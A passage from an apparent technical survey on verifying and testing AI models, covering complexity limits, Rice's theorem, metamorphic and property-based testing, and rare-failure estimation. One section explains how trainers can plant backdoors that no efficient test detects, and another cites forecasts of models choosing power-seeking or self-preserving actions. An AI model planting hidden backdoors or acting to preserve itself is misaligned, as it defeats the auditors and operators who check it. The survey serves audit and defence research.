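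The difficulty of certification also depends on the model's architecture. Feng and Stiller found a polynomial-time certification method for one class of deterministic models with a yes-or-no output. In this class, every layer but the last attends only to nearby tokens, and the last has a single attention head that attends to the whole prompt. Certification is co-NP-complete for models with two layers that attend to the whole prompt, even if each of those layers has only one head. Large language models have dozens of layers with many heads.

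The problem becomes much harder when the input can be any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study simplified transformers in which each attention head picks out a single token. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. The memory needed can therefore grow exponentially with the transformer's size. EXPSPACE-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this hardness doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

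A small transformer can check that its input is the record of an enormous count. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308. They also report a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for some transformers that calculate with unlimited precision, meaning no algorithm can always give the right answer.

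Deployed models accept only a limited number of tokens, so inputs of that length can't occur. The question of whether some prompt within the limit produces a bad output is again in NP.

### What Rice's theorem covers

Some authors argue that nobody can ever verify alignment, because verifying programs is undecidable. They start from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to all non-trivial properties of what programs compute, meaning properties that some programs have and others don't.

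No algorithm can correctly judge, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain forbidden sentence, because such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i without printing anything and then prints the forbidden sentence. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts on i, so an algorithm that could judge its safety could also determine whether M halts on i.

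*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI systems. Even with a program that judges whether any given output is acceptable, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would pass. One example is a system that contains a copy of a proposed alignment verifier, runs it on itself, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

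The theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but it allows one that is right about many programs and answers "unknown" for the rest. It also implies nothing about any single system. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always stops, so if its input has L bits, we could check all 2^L inputs. A language model has far too many possible prompts for this to be practical. The self-checking system is also no obstacle here, because a fixed network can't run a verifier much larger than itself.

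Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one fixed finite system is decidable but argues that this is not enough, because a general AI might rewrite itself. A lasting guarantee would have to cover whatever finite system it becomes next, and no algorithm can decide in advance, for every self-modifying system, whether safety will survive the next change.

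This is a good argument against certifying such a system only once. But its operators could demand a proof for each new version and reject any version without one. The theorem implies that they would then lose some safe improvements that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita treats restrictions of this kind as a sacrifice of generality. That loss is real, but it doesn't make all verification impossible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses these results to argue that no general procedure can certify alignment, but cautions that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

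### Agents with memory and tools

The argument is stronger for agents, because an agent runs a model in a loop that may never stop. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a program can. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits is not Turing complete, even if it writes out its reasoning. Its limited precision prevents it from doing arithmetic on expressions of every length. If the same kind of transformer can repeatedly read and update an unlimited memory with a few simple tools, the resulting agent can imitate any program one step at a time.

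*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) relies on idealisations, including attention scores multiplied by a factor that grows with input length, so it does not necessarily contradict the first result.

Rice's theorem applies to the class of agents with unlimited memory. Real agents have limited storage and usually a limit on the number of steps, so their behaviour is decidable in principle. This helps an auditor little in practice, because even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. An agent can also write a program and run it, so predicting the agent may require predicting an arbitrary program.

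Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from building a property into a system. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the system to stop after a set number of steps and replacing any output that the judging program rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs whatever the model computes. The judging program is difficult to write, as with the guaranteed-safe designs discussed earlier.

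### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In the arguments so far, nobody is trying to make verification fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest trainer. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model gives the answer it wants.

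The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers a tester with query access, who can choose inputs and see the outputs but can't see the weights. The trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no polynomial-time tester can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Even someone who has seen many inputs altered to trigger the backdoor can't work out how to alter a new one.

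Their second theorem shows that no efficient tester, even with full access to the weights and the training data, can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from an honest one. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem applies only to two simple training methods that rely on random features, one of which produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) or about finding hidden patterns in random data are hard.

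These theorems also limit what a verifier can certify. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can produce indistinguishable backdoored ones, in which a slight change to any input changes the answer. A sound verifier must never certify the backdoored networks. If it is also fast, it can't regularly certify the robust ones, because that would tell the two apart. An honest trainer could avoid this problem by supplying a proof of robustness with the network, since no valid proof exists for a backdoored network.

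Neither this work nor Wurm's classification implies the other. Without assuming a planted trigger, Wurm shows that some trigger questions are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can deliberately produce cases that defeat every efficient test.

### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the full-access result to any training method, provided that developers obfuscate the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code. The paper also describes a version for language models that hides the trigger in ordinary-looking text. Both results need stronger cryptographic assumptions, and known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

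*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant backdoors in networks with many layers without using obfuscation. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers may not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power can tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. The tester's advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

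The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input that produces almost the same output. This could help someone disguise an image from a system that compares images by their outputs. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs. The backdoor only gives the trainer a way to find them, which nobody else can do efficiently if standard lattice problems are hard.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. People without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

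These full-access results show that a clean test result can't, in general, rule out a backdoor. None of them covers a large language model trained and released in the usual way, so they don't show that today's models could contain a backdoor that nobody can detect.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't depend on detecting the backdoor. The client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but such proofs take a lot of computation. The client could also train the model further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows how much the trainer alters inputs to trigger it, but a trainer who knows about the noise can make larger alterations.

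### Searching for ordinary planted behaviour

Backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning have no cryptographic protection, so a search can succeed if it reaches the right inputs. Feng and Stiller measured how often a limited search fails. They planted secrets in language models. For each secret, they designed a set of 4,096 prompts and recorded the answers to all of them. In thirty combinations of secret and model, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, miss every leak in 41 per cent of those combinations.

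Even the exhaustive check gave a different verdict for one of 48 fine-tuned combinations when the models processed the prompts in batches instead of one at a time.

Other methods need information the auditor may not have. The retraining test by Kane and colleagues requires the auditor to suspect a specific behaviour, but not to know its trigger, and AntidoteRT requires examples of the trigger. An auditor who has neither is in a similar position to the investigating agent in AuditBench, which missed many planted behaviours even with its best tool.

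## Property-based and metamorphic testing of models

Auditors can't prove most properties of a large model, so they usually have to run it and look for violations. A property-based test combines a written property, an input generator, an oracle and shrinking, and some of these suit neural networks better than others.

### A fault in a thin strip

The example network is monotone on inputs between 0 and 1, but subtracting a third term gives it a fault:

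s(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 10·ReLU(x1 − 0.999)

The new term has no effect until x1 exceeds 0.999. Above that, it lowers the output by 10 per unit increase in x1, while the other two terms together raise it by at most 2. The output therefore falls as x1 rises, but only in a strip that contains 0.1 per cent of the inputs.

If x1 rises and x2 stays the same, the output must not fall. This property is as easy to write as one for a sorting function. It is a 2-safety property, so each test needs a pair of inputs.

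The test's chance of finding the fault depends on the generator. Suppose the generator draws a point uniformly at random and compares it with a neighbour whose x1 is very slightly lower. This can expose the fault only if the point lands in the strip, and the probability that a thousand points all miss is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the generator draws the two values of x1 independently, both must be close to 1, and only about one pair in 200,000 exposes the fault.

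Many generators try boundary values early, because programmers often make mistakes there. Such a generator would soon try x1 = 1. Comparing this with x1 = 0.999 exposes the fault, because with x2 at 0 the output falls from 1.998 to 1.99. Comparing x1 = 1 with the opposite boundary would miss the fault, since the output at x1 = 0 is 0. Boundary values help only because this fault lies at the edge of the domain. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce faults there, and a strip around x1 = 0.637 would be as hard to find as before.

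The oracle in this example only has to compare two numbers, so it avoids the mistakes that classifiers and judge models make about text.

Shrinking also works well on numeric inputs. Suppose the first failure has x2 at 0.4137 and x1 rising from 0.99931 to 0.99987. A shrinking tool can set x2 to 0, check that the output still falls, and then try rounder values of x1 until it reaches 0.999 and 1. An engineer can then see that x2 is irrelevant to the failure, which occurs near the upper end of x1's range.

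Prompts are harder to shrink, because deleting words can change what they mean. Suppose an auditor is checking that a model never refuses a harmless question, and the model refuses "Which household chemicals must I not mix, because they make poison gas?" Deleting six words leaves "Which household chemicals make poison gas?" If the model refuses this too, the tool keeps the shorter prompt, even though this refusal is easier to defend. When the property compares two prompts, the tool also has to keep them matched. Deleting "in France" from only one of two equivalent questions leaves two questions with different answers. A person or another model would have to check the meaning after every deletion.

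### Using a learned copy to direct the search

A generator can do better than guessing if it has some indication of where the violations are. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, get this from a decision tree that they train to imitate the model's answers on random inputs. A solver can analyse the tree completely, so it can find a pair of inputs on which the tree is not monotone, if there is one. The tree may be wrong about the model, as the automata that L* proposes may be, so they then run the real model on that pair to check whether the violation is real. If the real model is monotone there, they add its answers to the training data and train a better tree.

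They tried this on 90 models, training nine kinds of model on each of ten data sets and running at most about 1,000 tests per model. They compared it with Hypothesis, a Python version of QuickCheck, and with adaptive random testing, which chooses each new pair to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. The table shows how many models each method proved not to be monotone.

| Method | All 90 models | 10 neural networks | 10 LightGBM models |
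|---|---|---|---|
| Search directed by a decision tree | 68 | 8 | 2 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| Property-based testing (Hypothesis) | 42 | 4 | 0 |

The directed search was also the fastest method on every model. LightGBM, a training method, has an option that is supposed to guarantee monotonicity. In two of the ten LightGBM models, the directed search found a small number of pairs that violated this guarantee, which the other methods missed.

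The other methods found violations in nine models where the directed search had found none, so at least 77 of the 90 were not monotone. All nine came from two data sets that the models fitted poorly, and Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the trees generalised from this data differently than the models did. A tree can also direct the solver only to faults that affected the model outputs it was trained on. If no random input had landed in the thin strip, the tree would not have directed the solver there.

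The successor to this method, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), lets users write their own properties as assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the outputs. For fairness, a user assumes that two people differ only in sex and asserts that they get the same decision. MLCheck then trains a decision tree or a small neural network to copy the model, and generates the tests itself. It found pairs of people treated unfairly by models from two training algorithms designed to prevent discrimination. For one of these, trained on census data, it found 81 such pairs on average, while two specialised fairness testers found fewer than four each.

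Sharma and colleagues also tested networks with planted backdoors. They checked whether a network outputs the attacker's chosen digit whenever a known trigger appears in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. A counterexample is an image that contains the trigger but gets a different output. For networks trained with 10,000 poisoned images, MLCheck found a counterexample in every run when it used a neural network as the copy, while adaptive random testing never found one. Hypothesis stopped with an error after about 40 minutes without generating any usable tests, possibly because each image had 100 separate inputs.

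Such a counterexample shows only that the trigger fails on at least one image. The backdoor may still work on nearly all the others, so the result should not reassure an auditor. Like AntidoteRT, the test also requires the trigger to be known in advance.

### Metamorphic testing of language models

A metamorphic relation lets a tester check a language model without knowing the right answer. The tester changes an ordinary input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then compares the model's outputs for the two inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine this method with language models, either to test the models or to use them to help write the tests.

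In one example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), GPT-4o received a short text stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, along with a question asking which features glaciers form. It replied "unknown", which is correct because the text doesn't contain the answer. After the tester inserted extra spaces, it replied "cirque". Extra spaces shouldn't change the answer, so at least one reply had to be wrong, and the tool could report a fault without identifying which reply was wrong.

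*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports a much larger study by the same team using this tool. The team collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks. The models had to answer questions about a text, judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate how positive a text is, and name the relationship between two things in a text. Over 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4 and 21 per cent for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations, from 0 to 80 per cent.

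The researchers had correct answers for the original inputs, so they could compare the two kinds of test:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

In about 11 per cent of tests, checking the relation revealed a problem that comparing the output with the labelled answer did not. However, more than twice as many tests passed even though the model's original answer was wrong.

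Many of the violations were also false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all the violations could differ. In the tool paper, Cho and colleagues report false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task. An auditor should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for each relation before relying on that relation.

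Test results are also uncertain because they can vary randomly between runs. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. Of these, 28 per cent failed every time, and 38 per cent failed in at most half of the runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, because most failures recurred in a majority of runs. Their conclusion is reasonable for comparing failure rates over thousands of tests, but a single failed pair is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

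### How a relation can itself be wrong

For ordinary code, a metamorphic relation can be exact. A function that squares numbers, for example, must give the same result for x and −x, so any violation is a fault. For a language model, a relation such as "a paraphrase gets the same answer" depends on what counts as a paraphrase, and software has to generate a paraphrase for every test.

False alarms in the study most often came from input changes that were too large or too small. Under one relation, a spelling mistake should not affect the answer, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. A model that answers the garbled question differently isn't necessarily faulty.

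A substitution that works for one task can be wrong for another. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with the sentences "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both get the label "positive" from a model that uses three broad labels. But if the model gives a score on a fine scale, the second sentence should probably score higher, so a test that expects equal outputs would be wrong. Cho and colleagues make this point about "great" and "superb".

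Comparing outputs can also fail. The researchers used a small language model to judge whether two free-text answers meant the same thing, and it often failed to match "unknown" with other phrases that meant the answer was unknown. Some questions also have several right answers. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I can correctly say "son" once and "successor" the next time.

These problems also occur in safety tests. In the system-card study, some apparent violations were false alarms because the new wording had made a harmful request harmless.

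### Checking answers that nobody can grade

Metamorphic relations are especially useful when even experts don't know the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for sets of answers that cannot all be correct. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

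The first model tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. In tests on 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, then reduced this to 0 after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

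A genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies the positions with the largest disagreements found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

In the forecasting tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted events that had not yet happened. Fluri and colleagues scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. The last column of the table shows the effect of telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

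| Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrased questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Asking identical questions repeatedly showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. The instruction nearly solved the problem it targeted, but results on the other two checks got somewhat worse. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but later work has also found a lack of transfer between checks.

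Ambiguity is hard to avoid in the paraphrases. One question asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below 50 per cent "by 2035", and its paraphrase says "before 2035". A careful forecaster could give slightly different answers if "by 2035" includes that year. The threshold of 0.2 allows for small differences like this. Fluri and colleagues also checked the paraphrases by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some unsound ones.

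The third subject was bail decisions. GPT-3.5 received the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can see that these pairs of decisions are unacceptable without knowing the right decision in any of the cases.

### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten checks and measured inconsistency as a betting profit. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent. Someone who sells the forecaster a one-dollar bet on each at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, whatever happens. The researchers use a more elaborate market in which errors near 0 and 100 per cent cost more. For an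 event with probability p and an opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2·ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p + q = 1. It is about 0.010 for probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent, and about 0.057 for 89 and 1 per cent. Both pairs have sums ten points away from 100 per cent, but the second is worse because treating an 11 per cent risk as a 1 per cent risk is a bigger mistake than confusing 50 per cent with 40 per cent.

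Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones tended to make more accurate predictions. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others gave little information. But when the researchers adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, it improved only on the checks used for the adjustment, and its predictions did not become more accurate. Consistency therefore seems more useful as a measurement than as something to optimise.

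A model can also be consistent but wrong. A forecaster that answers "50 per cent" to every question satisfies both the opposite and paraphrase checks, and a hospital risk score that gives every patient the same number is monotone. This also happens in practice, as in the 27 per cent of metamorphic tests that passed despite a wrong answer.

For a safety audit, a metamorphic relation has to vary the part of the input that the bad behaviour depends on. A model that subtly favours one country may do so under every paraphrase of a question, and so pass a paraphrase test. Swapping the names of two countries in the question is more likely to reveal the preference. Similarly, a paraphrase test can expose a backdoor only if one of the two prompts happens to contain the trigger.

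### Properties written by language models

Programmers often find it hard to think of good properties, and language models can now do much of this work for ordinary code. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a program and its documentation, proposes properties, tests them and reports bugs. It produced 984 reports on 100 popular Python packages. After excluding the least promising fifth, the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged that 56 per cent described valid bugs and 32 per cent were both valid and worth reporting.

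In one valid report, the agent found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned a negative number when drawing from a distribution with no negative values. The maintainers accepted a fix. The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars. Maaz and colleagues note that the agent can't tell an unusual design decision from a bug.

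*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries AI agents can find. When told to write property-based tests from the documentation, the models found between 42 and 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81 per cent with these instructions but only 39 per cent when asked just to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. In a sample of failures by models using property-based tests, 62 per cent came from the input generator. Either its range did not include the inputs that trigger the bug, or the model had added a filter that discarded them.

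The source of a property also matters. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a language model test and repair small programs. Giving the tester an explicit list of rules, instead of a short task description and an instruction to cover edge cases, raised the share of programs that ended up correct by 38 percentage points. With the rules, the tests wrongly rejected none of the correct programs, compared with 33 per cent without them. A property-based tester without the rules caught 28 of 30 bugs, but it also invented requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi hid the code from the tester because a model that reads faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended.

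*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta et al., 2026) studied this circularity in 25 complete applications written by AI agents. One testing agent derived its properties from the code alone. The other had to write its first properties from the requirements document before it could open the code. Of the 169 likely bugs they found, 70 were found by both agents, 56 only by the one that started from the requirements, and 43 only by the one that used the code alone. The bugs found only by the agent that started from the requirements were more often violations of what users had been promised, while those found only by the code-only agent were more often crashes on malformed input. A language model decided which bugs were valid, and people agreed with it on all 25 that they checked.

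In one chat application, the requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The code that removed members followed this rule, but the code that displayed the "remove" button did not. Both agents noticed the disagreement, but the agent that had read only the code proposed changing the removal code, which was correct. That change would have made both parts follow the wrong rule.

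The same thing can happen with a trained model. If a language model proposes properties to fit a chatbot's transcripts, a habit of flattering users may become part of the specification. An auditor can reduce this risk by following the order Shukla and colleagues used and deriving the first properties from the developer's statement of intended behaviour, before showing the proposing model any outputs. The transcripts can then help it choose inputs that might break those properties. Shukla and colleagues expect their method to work less well when the requirements are thin or out of date, and descriptions of how a language model should behave are usually much less precise than those for a chat application.

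## What a finite sample says about rare violations

A well-trained model passes most of its tests, so an auditor often has only clean runs to judge a claim about frequency from, such as "at most one answer in a million is harmful". Elementary statistics shows how little these runs can prove about rare violations, and several newer methods try to learn more from the same number of runs.

### The rule of three

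Suppose a model violates a property with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, because any higher rate would make n clean tests even less likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

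After 10,000 tests without a violation, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most 3 in 10,000. A rate that high would produce 300,000 violations in a billion queries. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a violation. If one of the 10,000 tests finds a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7 in 10,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula from 1934, gives exact bounds for any number of violations.

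The tests have to be independent. A set of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, is weaker evidence than 10,000 separate questions, because a model that handles a question safely will probably handle many of its rewordings safely too.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the same limit for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Designers of passenger aircraft aimed for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a year without failing should give it only an even chance of running another year without failing.

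### Chance in the prompt and chance in the answer

A language model's failure rate depends on chance in both which prompt arrives and which answer the model samples. Suppose model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, while model B always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others. An auditor who draws random prompts and samples one answer to each will measure the same rate for both.

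Someone who asks model A the same question 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Repeating a question to model B, which behaves like a model with a trigger, doesn't raise the chance of a harmful answer, but anyone who knows the right prompt gets one every time.

Real models often behave somewhat like model A. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

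These shares are accurate only if the judge model almost never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a hit on about 63 per cent of the questions. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than this, at least on Olmo's answers.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate that is accurate for one prompt may be far off for similar ones.

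### Estimates from importance sampling and activations

An auditor can improve on plain random sampling with importance sampling, which means testing more of the inputs that are likely to cause violations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in 100,000. A thousand random prompts would probably all pass. If the auditor instead draws prompts so that half contain the word, about 500 of the 1,000 fail. Prompts with the word are 50,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The weighted total is 0.01 failures per 1,000 prompts, or one in 100,000, which is the correct rate.

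The method's estimate is right on average as long as every failing prompt has some chance of appearing in the test. But an auditor who never thinks of the word that triggers the failure will nearly always get an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or Python code. Each estimator had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, and could run the model only 65,536 times. The researchers measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion prompts.

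Two of the estimators use importance sampling. They calculate how much each input token raises the target token's score, then sample prompts in which the helpful tokens are more common. Activation extrapolation uses ordinary prompts instead of searching for ones that fail. Its best version records the model's final activation on each prompt and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many of these would produce the target token. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

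Importance sampling was the most accurate in these tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find a failing input. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Cryptographic backdoors are hard to find for a similar reason.

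Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the benchmark and found a weakness in the scoring. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each estimator's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

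Parulekar and Liu's own estimator breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. If half of all activations pass a first threshold, half of those pass the next, and so on, the probability of passing 30 thresholds is 2^−30, or about one in a billion. At each stage, the estimator discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random. The moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's real activations, so a poor fit makes the estimate wrong.

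The best estimator depended on the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. When these were roughly equal, the new estimator was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer ones. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A safety auditor has reason to prefer the heavier penalty, since an estimate of zero is easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

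All these results concern a single output token. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this version, and reduce each answer's weight by how much more likely the vector made it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so they can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

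### Forecasts from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that no test has produced yet. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be measured even when it is tiny. They then try to predict how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

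Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that the highest values often follow a simple pattern. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues use, −ln(p) for the worst prompt, where p is its elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = e^−16, about one in 9 million, and the worst of 1,000 has p = e^−8, about one in 3,000. The tenfold increase has halved −ln(p), so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is e^−4, or 1.8 per cent, and for 100,000 it is e^−2, or 13.5 per cent. In practice, they fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

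They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give one particular sentence of instructions. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000:

| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

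The baseline fits a standard distribution to all the prompts instead of just the highest-scoring ones. Of the extreme-value forecasts, 72 per cent were within one order of magnitude of the true value, so much of the average error comes from a minority of large misses. The extreme-value method also forecast how system prompts might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in two-option questions. Its average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

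These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect them to extend further, but checking this for billions of queries would cost too much. The forecasts also depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the prompts in use. The method can also miss a trigger, because it treats the worst prompts as more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. If a model is safe on everything except one prompt in 100 million, the ten highest values in a test of 1,000 contain no sign of the exception.

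### How BEAVER bounds a probability

Estimates and forecasts can be wrong by an unknown amount. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds for a single prompt. This works because a language model computes the exact probability of every possible next token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply those of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer.

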